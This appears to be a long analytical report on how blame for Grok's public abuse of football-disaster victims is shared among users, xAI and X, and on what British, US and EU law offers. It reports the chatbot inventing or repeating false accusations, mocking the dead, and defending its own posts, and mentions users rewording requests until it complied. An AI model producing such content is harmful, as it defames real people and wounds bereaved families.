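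Suppose he had paid a comedian to insult his neighbour, and the comedian had joked about the neighbour's dead child. Most people would blame him for commissioning an insult and the comedian for choosing the subject. Grok is not a person, so it cannot take the comedian's share of the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a machine determines something that matters and no human being clearly decided it. It seems fairer to give at least some of the comedian's share to the people who trained and deployed the machine than to blame the user for everything.

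The Ars Technica article *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* makes a related objection to the pen comparison, pointing out that the same prompt can produce different outputs. It adds that the US Copyright Office refuses to register AI-generated works partly because users have too little control over them. So the user is not the author of every detail, but that doesn't excuse him, just as using a ghostwriter doesn't excuse someone who commissions a libel.

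Some users do control the output as an author would. On 29 August 2026 Musk asked Grok to roast the singer Billie Eilish for criticising capitalism while selling perfume. PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* (2026) reports that he called the first attempt "boring", asked for something longer, wittier and "at least a little vulgar", and judged the next version "a little better". Grok added the price of the perfume and the value of a house, but Musk chose the target, the accusation and the tone, and rejected a draft. That made him the post's author in a sense that the user behind the Munich post was not.

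### Pen maker, publisher or employer

xAI sets Grok's tone, decides what it should refuse, and can change both while people are using it, whereas a pen maker has no influence over what customers write after they buy the pen. In February 2025 an employee used Grok's system prompt to tell it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone and that the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

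*Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, goes further and argues that chatbots ultimately "express what their creators tell them to". One of its examples is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers found the part of their model Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. Asked for a love story, the altered model wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. The conclusion is too strong, because developers also get results they did not want, as xAI did when Grok praised Hitler. They control a chatbot's tendencies much better than its individual sentences. Even this partial control is enough to make the comparison with a pen fail, since a pen has no tendencies to control.

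Musk has criticized a rival's chatbot for its output rather than treating it as only a tool. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, he called the model's content "insane", and Google switched off the feature until it had fixed the problem. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) contrasts this with January, when he dismissed calls to restrict Grok as attempts to suppress free speech.

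A newspaper is a closer comparison. It is responsible for the readers' letters it prints because an editor chose to print them. Nobody at xAI chose to publish the Hillsborough post. But a newspaper that set up a machine to print every letter unread could hardly defend itself by saying that no editor had seen the offensive ones, because it had decided to publish without looking. xAI's staff could not have read every reply before it was posted, but the company could at least have had software check them.

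The company that runs a chatbot is best compared to an employer. Suppose a shop assistant will read out anything a customer wants over the loudspeaker. A customer asks for something vulgar about another shopper, and the assistant mocks that shopper's dead brother. The customer behaved badly, but so did the shop, which trained the assistant, gave him the loudspeaker and told him to be entertaining. The shop is hardly less responsible if the manager was out of the room at the time.

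The comparison fails because the human assistant could have refused and deserves some of the blame, whereas Grok cannot take a share of it. A company that describes its chatbot as a wayward employee therefore understates its own responsibility.

Responsibility also depends on who publishes the abuse. The user who asked about Hillsborough knew the reply would be public, so he shares the blame for its publication. But in a private chat, he alone would have decided whether to publish the text. On X, the reply appeared publicly before he could read it and change his mind.

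### What the company and the users could foresee

It is easier to blame a maker for misuse it could have expected, and xAI had plenty of warning by March 2026. In July 2025 Grok had falsely accused the owner of an X account of celebrating children's deaths, and in January 2026 users had copied one another's requests to undress people. Ofcom also asked xAI that month what it was doing to protect British users.

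How foreseeable the football posts were depends on how specifically one describes them. xAI could certainly have expected that users would have Grok abuse real people and that a successful request would spread. It can more plausibly say that it did not expect taunts about the Munich air disaster, which an engineer in California may never have heard of. But an operator can train a chatbot not to mock disasters without predicting which ones users will choose, and after that weekend xAI could no longer say that it did not expect such taunts.

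Users are also more responsible for abuse they could foresee. The first person to ask for something vulgar about United supporters may not have known that Grok would bring up the crash, but anyone who copied the request after seeing that reply did. The trend therefore made later users more responsible for the content, and the company more responsible for failing to stop it.

Misuse also becomes more predictable if weak safeguards attract people who want to misuse the product. In a lawsuit against xAI that Techdirt describes, the plaintiffs allege that a man chose Grok to make sexual images of his stepdaughter because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". The plaintiffs' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), say xAI advertised a "Spicy Mode" as a benefit for paying subscribers. If the plaintiffs' allegations are right, xAI could have expected to attract such users and was earning money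 from the feature that attracted them.

xAI's own figures point the same way. In the Harwood complaint it says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material. The Next Web takes these numbers as evidence both that xAI's filters work and that the problem is large. A company that counts misuse in tens of thousands cannot treat the next case as a surprise, at least for images.

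### The free-speech case against intervention

One can agree with Reason that adults may make tasteless jokes and still think Grok should not write them. If Grok declines, the user loses its help with the writing, which is a small loss for someone who wants to insult a football club. He can still write the joke himself and post it under his own name.

The loss could grow as more people write with chatbots. A refusal will then look less like a shop declining a commission and more like a word processor that won't print certain sentences. If a few companies supply nearly all chatbots and refuse the same subjects, their rules could affect what people say in public. That is a better reason to worry about refusals than anything about the football posts themselves.

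Reason's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If Grok's post is the user's speech, his freedom of expression is at stake, but it is odd that his own speech appeared under another name and that he had not read it. If the post is the company's speech, xAI can claim freedom of expression for itself, but it can no longer say that it only made a tool, because it is the speaker.

DiResta and Szóka, who study online manipulation and technology law, separate three claims people make when they complain of censorship: that someone suppressed speech, that this broke the law, and that it violated the values behind free speech. The first claim is true of the Hillsborough post, because X deleted it. On the second, the First Amendment restricts governments, not private platforms, so a platform's own decision to delete a post does not violate it. The third depends on what the post contributed to public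 life, and a false taunt about 97 dead people contributed very little.

But Reason's complaint is mainly about the British government. The government condemned the posts and mentioned the duty to prevent illegal material in the same statement, so X could have taken the statement as a warning about lawful posts. A company that fears a large fine may delete more than the law requires, and nobody would then have to prove in court that a joke was illegal. Ministers can reduce this danger by saying which posts they consider unlawful and which they merely dislike.

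Two of Reason's supporting examples are weak. It says that Lucy Connolly received a 31-month sentence for a tweet criticising mass immigration, but the tweet also said that people could set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers for all she cared, and she pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred. Reason also cites a figure from The Times of 33 arrests a day for offensive online messages, but those arrests were made under laws that also cover threats and harassing private messages, so the figure does not show how many people the police arrest for bad jokes.

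### The case for blaming the company

On the opposing view, the company deserves most or all of the blame because it has far more power over what happens. Suppose 1,000 people each ask Grok for a taunt about a disaster, and it writes 600 of them. Each user could have prevented at most one of those taunts, while xAI could have prevented nearly all of them with better training or a filter. The company also gains from the attention the posts attract. The users are often anonymous, so a rule that blames only them will often leave nobody accountable.

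However, a company isn't guilty of something just because it could have prevented it. A telephone company could prevent every threatening call by shutting down its network, but nobody blames it for staying open. The case against xAI is stronger because xAI could have stopped Grok from mocking the dead without shutting it down, and because Grok generated the abuse, whereas a telephone network only carries what callers say.

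A more serious difficulty is that companies would decide what people may joke about. A company that expects blame for every cruel joke has a reason to write a broad rule, such as a ban on insulting real people or joking about any death. Such a rule would stop the taunts about Munich, but it would also stop a sketch about the police commander at Hillsborough, a survivor's black humour and the roast of Eilish. The roast mocked a public figure for something she had chosen to do, and free expression ought to protect that kind of joke. Musk could have published it another way, but a satirist with no following might not be able to.

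DiResta and Szóka want companies to take responsibility, but they argue that punishing a platform for any illegal image it failed to block, however careful it had been, would lead it to remove lawful material. The danger is probably greater with jokes, because software can match a known image against a database, while a joke depends on context. Ali Law of TikTok told MPs on 9 March that his company still wants to "make space for satirical content" when it assesses deepfakes. That takes judgement, and a company that feared punishment would find it safer to delete the content.

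Blaming only the company would also excuse the users. The person who typed the false accusation against Jota did so on purpose. If everyone treats the reply as a product fault, that person can reason that the request was acceptable because Grok didn't refuse it.

### Shared responsibility

In BBC's *Hillsborough survivors 'appalled' by Grok AI posts*, a woman criticises both a man who she says can now use Grok "in an abusive and malicious way" and whoever was "sitting at home behind a phone or a computer" and thought such an instruction was entertainment.

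This position is coherent because blame does not have to be divided up. If two men rob a shop together, each is fully guilty of the robbery. Someone can therefore blame xAI heavily for the Munich post without blaming the user any less. But if a court awards a victim £10,000, whatever the user pays reduces what the company has to pay, which is why xAI's lawsuit makes the two questions look like one.

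Sharing responsibility can let everyone involved blame someone else. xAI can blame users for their requests, users can blame Grok for its answers, and X can say that xAI's safeguards are another company's responsibility. Shared responsibility is useful only if each party answers for something specific. Users answer for what they ask, the developer for how the model tends to respond, the operator for publishing the answer, and the platform for leaving it up. In March 2026, the developer, operator and platform were all part of the same corporate group.

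The balance also differs from post to post. These are the facts that would change it most:

| Fact about the post | Who deserves more blame |
|---|---|
| The user supplied the false claim or named the disaster | The user |
| The user named only a target, and the chatbot added the disaster | The developer |
| The chatbot refused, and the user reworded the request until it complied | The user |
| The operator told the chatbot to be edgy or to match the tone of the thread | The operator |
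| The chatbot's account published the reply before the user could read it | The operator |
| The user read the reply and then shared it | The user |
| The chatbot had produced similar abuse before | The developer and operator, and any user who copied the earlier request |
| The post stayed up after someone reported it | The platform |

By these tests, the user and xAI each bear a heavy share of the blame for the accusation against Jota. The user supplied it, and Grok repeated a serious accusation against a real man and published it at once. In the Munich case, xAI is more to blame than the user if the press reports of the request are complete. If an earlier post in the thread named the crash, some of the blame would shift to whoever wrote that post. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat a false accusation against Musk that they had put in their own profiles. They supplied nearly all of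 the content, and xAI's main fault was letting its account publish it unchecked.

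## What the law requires of platforms, developers and users

A person can be to blame for a cruel post without breaking any law. In Britain, whether a taunt about Hillsborough is illegal, and whether X has to remove it, depends on where it appears, who counts as its author and what that author intended. The right to sue over it depends largely on whether its target is alive.

### When the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot

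The Online Safety Act puts duties on companies that run user-to-user services, where users can encounter what other users generate, upload or share, as well as search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that a chatbot is not regulated at all if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography.

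Even when the Act covers a company, the company's duties on illegal content apply to its chatbot's output only if users share it with one another or encounter it in or through search results. The same taunt can therefore be covered or not, depending on how it reaches a user.

| Where the taunt appears | Do the duties on illegal content cover it? |
|---|---|
| A private chat, written without a web search | No |
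| A private chat, written after a web search | Unclear |
| A group chat between several users and the chatbot | Yes |
| A user's post on X, pasted from a private chat | Yes |
| A public reply from Grok's account on X | Probably |

Even where the answer is yes, X has to act only if the taunt is illegal.

Private chats with a chatbot fall outside the Online Safety Act because Parliament designed it to limit how harmful material spreads between people. The position is unclear when a chatbot searches the web, because the search duties may cover only the pages it finds and not the text it writes about them, as Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*. Chatbot text that a user pastes into a post is the simplest case, because Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms that the Act treats AI-generated posts that users share like posts people write themselves.

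Grok's public replies are harder to classify. Under section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, user-generated content includes anything a user generates with "an automated tool applied by the user". A bot can also count as a user if it interacts with users' content and neither the platform's provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* concludes that posts from a provider's own accounts are not user-generated, whether a chatbot or an employee writes them, and that the provider has no duty to act on them.

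On that reading, X might have to remove a fan's taunt about Hillsborough but not one from its own chatbot. But X would struggle to rely on that reading. If Grok is only a tool, as its defenders say, then the user applied the tool and the reply is user-generated. If xAI is a separate supplier that runs Grok's account, as X's letter to MPs implied, then Grok is another company's bot and counts as a user. For the reply to fall outside the Act, X would have to argue both that Grok is not its users' tool and that xAI runs it on X's behalf. Even then, the argument would not cover copies of the reply posted by other users.

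### Whether the football posts were illegal

Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to certain criminal offences, wherever its author was. Parliament listed some of these as priority offences, and platforms must take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering content that amounts to one. HSF Kramer's *What is illegal content and what are the key duties* (2024) explains that most other offences count too, but only if the victim or intended victim is an individual. For these, platforms' main duty is to remove the content swiftly once they know about it.

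Elliott quoted Grok's argument that its Hillsborough post was not hate speech because the law does not protect football fans. The table lists the main offences in England and Wales that might apply to that weekend's posts.

| Offence | What the words must be | What the author must intend or know |
|---|---|---|
| Stirring up racial hatred | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intends to stir up racial hatred, or is likely to |
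| Stirring up religious hatred | Threatening | Intends to stir up religious hatred |
| Intentional harassment, alarm or distress | Threatening, abusive or insulting, and someone must suffer as a result | Intends to cause harassment, alarm or distress |
| Improper use of a public communications network | Grossly offensive, indecent, obscene or menacing | For gross offence, intends it or knows the words may cause it |
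| Malicious communications | Grossly offensive or indecent | Aims to cause distress or anxiety |
| False communications | False information | Knows it is false and intends to cause harm that is more than trivial |

Grok's claim that supporters of a club are neither a racial nor a religious group is correct. But it does not make the post lawful, because only the first two offences in the table depend on such a group.

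The law on religious hatred is also narrower than Grok's argument implies. It requires threatening words and expressly protects ridicule, insult and abuse of religions. The posts about Islam and Hinduism could therefore be lawful, unless they threatened people or attacked them for their race. The football posts may be more likely to be criminal.

Prosecutors already treat tragedy chanting as a public order offence. In June 2023, James White went to the FA Cup final in a Manchester United shirt that mocked the number of people killed at Hillsborough. He pleaded guilty to displaying threatening or abusive writing likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress. The court fined him £1,000 and banned him from football matches for four years. His offence, under section 5 of the Public Order Act 1986, is a priority offence in the Online Safety Act, as is the intentional version in the table. But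 section 5 requires the words to be within the hearing or sight of someone likely to be harassed, alarmed or distressed by them, a condition that a shirt worn at Wembley meets more easily than a post on X.

In Elliott's article, Grok's answer dismissed these prosecutions as a "different context". That was a fair point about section 5, but the answer left out the laws on electronic messages. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*, two older statutes still cover grossly offensive messages, although Parliament moved the offences on false and threatening messages into the Online Safety Act in January 2024.

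The closest precedent is the prosecution of Paul Bussetti over a video about the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. In 2018 he filmed guests at a bonfire party laughing as they burned a cardboard model of the tower, and sent the video to two WhatsApp groups, from which it spread to the public. A magistrate acquitted him, but the High Court overturned the acquittal. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to sending a grossly offensive video and received a suspended prison sentence. The video was tragedy abuse, and the prosecution did not have to prove that its victims shared a protected characteristic.

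Courts have applied the same offence to mockery of a single dead person. In 2022 a Scottish sheriff gave Joseph Kelly 150 hours of unpaid work for an abusive tweet about the charity fundraiser Captain Sir Tom Moore, posted the day after Moore died. The offence covers the whole United Kingdom, so it could also apply to the posts about Ibrox.

Grok also defended what it wrote as banter, a defence that English courts take seriously. In 2012 the High Court quashed the conviction of Paul Chambers, who had joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport. The judges said that the offence of sending menacing messages was not meant to reduce banter or humour, even when it was distasteful or painful to its targets. Judges must also respect freedom of expression when they decide whether a message is grossly offensive. Under a test the House of Lords set out in 2006, they ask whether reasonable people in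 an open and just multiracial society would find the message grossly offensive in its context.

The Hillsborough post could well meet that test. It combined crude abuse with an accusation that a jury had rejected, and, unlike Chambers's joke, it attacked victims of a real disaster. But courts reach different conclusions on similar facts, as Bussetti's case shows, and no court has ruled on Grok's posts. A prosecution for false communications would be harder. The user who asked for something vulgar about Liverpool apparently made no claim about blame, so a prosecutor could hardly prove that he knew the accusation was false. The case would be stronger against the user who, Reason reports, called Diogo Jota a brother killer in the request.

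Even a grossly offensive post may not count as illegal content for X's purposes, because Ofcom classes the network offence as non-priority, and such an offence counts only if it has an individual victim. The offence can be complete before anyone reads the message, which makes it hard to say who the victim is. Ofcom provisionally decided in its *Illegal harms further consultation torture and animal cruelty* that platforms should use this offence to remove videos of animal cruelty and human torture. Its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, which helps platforms decide what is illegal, now has a separate annex on the offence. If the offence can cover those videos, relatives and survivors have at least an arguable case that it covers abuse aimed at them.

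### Whose state of mind counts

Every offence in the table depends at least partly on what someone intended, knew or should have expected. A language model has no intent in the sense that criminal law requires, so prosecutors have to look for a person behind the post.

The user is the most obvious candidate for prosecution. The network offence covers both the sender of a grossly offensive message and anyone who "causes" it to be sent. Someone who tags a reply bot and asks for vulgar abuse about Hillsborough knows that the reply will be public and wants it to offend. The case against the user is weaker if they named only a target and the chatbot introduced the disaster, because they may not have known what the reply would contain.

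It would be hard to convict xAI. In English law, prosecutors normally prove a company's state of mind through its senior people, and nothing suggests that any of them knew about the post before it appeared. They could have foreseen abuse of this kind, but foreseeing a general risk is not the same as being aware that a particular message may be grossly offensive.

A platform deciding whether to remove a post needs less proof than a court. Under section 192 of the Act, it must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence. If a bot generated the content, section 192(7) requires the platform to consider the mental state of the person who controls the bot or, if it doesn't know who that is, of whoever it may assume does. This contradicts Taylor Wessing's statement that the Act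 does not expressly deal with the mental state behind a chatbot's post.

It is less clear who controls Grok. Parliament probably had in mind simpler bots, whose owners write the messages. Grok's users decide when it replies and roughly what about, but xAI is the more natural choice because it writes the system prompt and can switch the bot off. Oddly, the Hillsborough post could then count as user-generated, because a user applied the tool, but not be illegal, because nobody at xAI intended it or knew about it. X could avoid that result by treating the request and the reply together as an offence by the user, who caused the message.

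### Ofcom's response and its investigation of X

When the football posts appeared, Ofcom said in a general statement quoted by GOAL that companies must assess the risk of people in Britain encountering illegal content, take steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content quickly when they become aware of it. Companies that fail to do so can expect enforcement. Ofcom did not say that the posts about Hillsborough or Munich were illegal.

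When the football posts appeared, Ofcom was already investigating X over the sexualised images that Grok was making of real people. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave the company until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users. It opened the investigation on 12 January, eight weeks before the football posts, to examine whether X had assessed the risks properly, taken suitable steps to prevent illegal content and removed it quickly (Ofcom, 2026).

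On 17 February Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok for that investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Ofcom's researchers planned to use the regulator's own accounts and devices during February and March. They may therefore have been testing Grok on the weekend of the football posts, but the announcement concerned the existing case and does not show that they tested it for insults.

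Ofcom said in February that the Act did not let it investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, although it was considering a separate case about age checks for pornography. Parliament has since closed part of the gap for images by making it an offence, from 6 February, to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. There is no equivalent offence of privately asking a chatbot for a cruel joke.

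Separately from the investigation, Ofcom (2026) accepted commitments from X on 15 May about illegal hate and terrorist content. X promised to review reports made through its tool for British users within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. It would measure its performance against both targets over three months and send Ofcom figures every quarter for a year.

These targets leave room for long delays. If X reviewed 85 per cent of reports in 10 hours and the rest in 100 hours, the average would be

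0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 hours

and X would meet both targets, although about one report in seven had waited more than four days. The targets also concern how quickly X reviews a post and not whether it removes it. And since football supporters are not a protected group, X could meet every target for hate content without anyone reviewing a report about Hillsborough.

X sent its first quarterly figures in the autumn. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X met the review targets. Ofcom still had doubts about how effectively X removed illegal material, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

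Also on 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X. It had discovered that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography, and X had fixed the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) says the regulator will concentrate on illegal content. It has stopped investigating whether X met its duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, and made no findings on them. Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

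A decision against X would not necessarily help the Hillsborough families. Ofcom judges a company's systems and does not tell platforms which posts to remove. It could treat the football posts as evidence of how X handles illegal content, but only if it thought the posts were illegal.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) reports that Ofcom had issued 31 fines, worth more than £7 million in total, to 11 providers. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2 per cent of the total. Most of the others were small foreign companies. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, expects large companies to be more likely to pay because they tend to have assets in Britain.

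In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it currently has to show a continuing breach. Griffiths wants Parliament to relax this requirement and let Ofcom order urgent temporary measures. Only the temporary measures would be likely to make much difference to a trend like the one in March, which lasted a few days.

### Plans to cover every chatbot

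The British government promised in February 2026 to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, which its press release described as closing a loophole. Ministers proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that, according to the law firm CMS, would create a broad power to change the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, without passing another Act. Parliament granted the power later that year.

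The government has not yet used this power. On 8 December 2026 ministers opened a seven-week consultation on how to do so. It closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations will go to Parliament in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The plans also cover generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters reports in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and are asking how to close the gap in the law rather than whether to.

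Rei-Anderson, who teaches technology law, had warned in February that adding chatbots to the Act might not work. The Act requires companies to consider how widely content may spread, which makes little sense for an answer that one person reads. Companies might have to monitor private conversations, and sites that host thousands of downloadable models might have to test each one. A separate category for chatbots could address some of these objections, depending on the duties ministers attach to it.

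Extending the Act to private chats would probably do little about abuse concerning real tragedies. The change concerns illegal content, and the risks ministers have listed include child abuse images, fraud, terrorism and encouragement of suicide, but not mockery of the dead. The Act probably covered Grok's posts on X already. The obstacle in March was uncertainty about whether those posts were illegal, which the change would not resolve.

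### Defamation of the living and the dead

Only the living can sue for defamation in England, so neither Jota's estate nor his widow could sue on his behalf over the accusation that he murdered his brother. Relatives can sue only if a post also damages their own reputation, for example by accusing them of covering up a crime.

The rule is not universal. In Portugal, where Jota came from, seriously offending the memory of a dead person is a crime for 50 years after the death. It is unclear whether Portuguese prosecutors could or would act over a post by an American chatbot.

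In *Putistin v. Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an attack on a dead relative's reputation can affect a person's own private life. The applicant's father had played in a famous football match in occupied Kyiv in 1942, and a newspaper article suggested that some of the players had collaborated with the Germans. The court ruled against the son because the article did not name his father and affected the son only remotely. A post that names Jota and accuses him of murder would affect his family much more directly. Families could cite the case in support of a claim, but it does not establish that they have one.

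Living people can sue for defamation in England if a statement has seriously harmed their reputation or is likely to. Supporters cannot normally sue as a group, because a statement about thousands of people rarely identifies any of them, but a survivor whom Grok accused by name would not face that problem. English law gives website operators a defence when somebody else posted the statement. That defence may not protect X when the statement comes from Grok, which belongs to the same corporate group. But xAI is American, so the claimant would have to show that England was clearly the most appropriate place to sue. American courts will also refuse to enforce an English defamation judgment unless English law protected the defendant's speech as much as American law would, or the defendant would have lost under American law too.

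The best-known American case began in 2023, when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon found the error and did not publish the claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The judge held that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, that he had suffered no damage he could be compensated for, and that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors.

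All these points would be weaker against a reply bot. The bot's answers can damage a reputation immediately, and they reach strangers who may never have seen a warning. Fault would still be hard to prove. Public figures in the United States must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, a standard designed for human writers. A company that left a false post up after a complaint would be easier to sue, because somebody there would know about it.

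Other claimants have had mixed results:

- Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing's AI search confused him with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms.
- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot said he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within months and took him on as an adviser on political bias. He later sued Google over similar claims.
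- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI summary said that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says it lost customers, which would give it the evidence of damage that Walters lacked.
- Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He later dropped the matter.

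In the most relevant ruling for reply bots, the regional court in Hamburg, Germany, issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025 because Grok's account on X had falsely said that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign organisation. The court treated the statement as xAI's own, even though the chatbot had generated it, because xAI's account had published it. The order does not bind courts outside Germany.

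Bereaved families sometimes have claims that do not depend on reputation. In England, someone who repeatedly targets a relative with abuse may be liable for harassment, though a single post is not enough. A court can order the harasser to stop and pay damages. American law offers families less. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against a dead marine's father, who had sued protesters for picketing the funeral with signs celebrating soldiers' deaths, because the signs dealt with matters of public concern. A joke that a user requested for fun might receive less protection, but the case shows that American courts will tolerate very cruel speech.

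### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user writes a libel on X, the victim can normally sue the user but not X. The law defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. There is a dispute about who provides the information when a chatbot writes it.

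Some argue that companies are legally protected because a model builds its answer from text that other people wrote, in response to a user's request. Courts have protected search engines that display misleading extracts from other people's pages, and supporters of this argument see a chatbot's answer as an extension of those extracts. They also warn that without protection, companies might refuse to let chatbots discuss living people at all.

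The opposing argument begins with the words "in part". Unlike a search extract, which repeats text that exists elsewhere, a chatbot can produce an accusation that nobody has ever made. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not protect what generative AI creates. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument in another case, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting other people's material and so would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling.

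American courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. For Grok's posts, the answer would depend on whether the user or Grok supplied the accusation. If a user had made the Jota request about a living footballer, xAI could argue that the user supplied the accusation and Grok only elaborated on it. If the user had asked only for a vulgar roast and Grok had invented the murder accusation, xAI itself would have contributed the unlawful part. Wyden and Cox's view seems better for invented accusations, because no one else could have provided them. Walters's case did not settle the question, since the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on other grounds.

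Section 230 matters less for the actual football posts, because there would usually be no claim for it to block. In the United States, too, the dead cannot sue for defamation, and a crowd of thousands is too large a group for any one member to sue over a statement about all of them.

### European Union and data protection law

The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The European Commission opened an investigation into X and Grok over the sexualised images on 26 January 2026. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that the investigation also covers X's change to a system that uses Grok to recommend posts. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading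 verification badges.

The EU law could be easier to apply to abuse about tragedies than the British one in one respect, because regulators can ask whether X assessed the risks of a new feature before launching it, without first proving that each post was illegal. But the law does not name mockery of the dead as a risk, and the football posts were not the reason the Commission opened its case.

EU law also distinguishes a company's own words from its users', and gives hosting services some protection from liability for information that users provide. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that the Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest rules as a search engine. Stan argues that this covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that generates replies, and that classifying it as a platform would have given OpenAI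 a liability shield. That shield might not have offered much protection for invented accusations, since no user provides them.

Data protection law gives living people a right to accuracy that, unlike a defamation claim, does not depend on serious harm. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British version, people can ask a company to correct or erase false personal data about them, complain to a regulator and sometimes claim compensation. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

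A language model is much harder to correct than a database, because no single entry contains the false claim. A company can block a name or filter answers, but the model may still repeat the claim in other words. Companies can also invoke freedom of expression, especially for jokes and opinions.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February 2026. According to Ofcom's update that day, the investigation covers whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Rei-Anderson considers privacy law a promising alternative to stretching the Online Safety Act.

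British data protection law does not cover the dead, because personal data must be about a living individual. EU law leaves this to each country, and Portugal lets heirs exercise some rights over a dead person's sensitive data and data about their private life. If a post about Jota also mentioned his widow, she would have rights over the part about her.

### Remedies compared

The table assumes that the targets live in England and that Grok has published the abuse on X.

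| Remedy | Living named person | Bereaved family | Group of fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to X | X must remove the post if it is illegal, and may remove it under its own rules | The same | The same, but a rule on hate speech is unlikely to help |
| Report to the police | Possible for grossly offensive, threatening or knowingly false messages | Possible, as the Grenfell video shows | Possible, but fans may find it harder to identify a victim |
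| Complaint to Ofcom | Can inform an investigation but will not get a single post removed | The same | The same |
| Defamation claim in England | Yes, if the post causes or is likely to cause serious harm | Not for the dead, only for an attack on a relative's own reputation | No, unless the post identifies individual fans |
| Defamation claim in the United States | Yes, but fault is hard to prove and Section 230 may apply | Not for the dead | Not for a large group |
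| Harassment claim in England | Yes, for repeated and targeted abuse | Yes, if the abuse targets living relatives | Only for individual fans whom someone targets |
| Data protection rights | Correction, erasure, a complaint and sometimes compensation | Only for information about living relatives | Only for information about identifiable fans |
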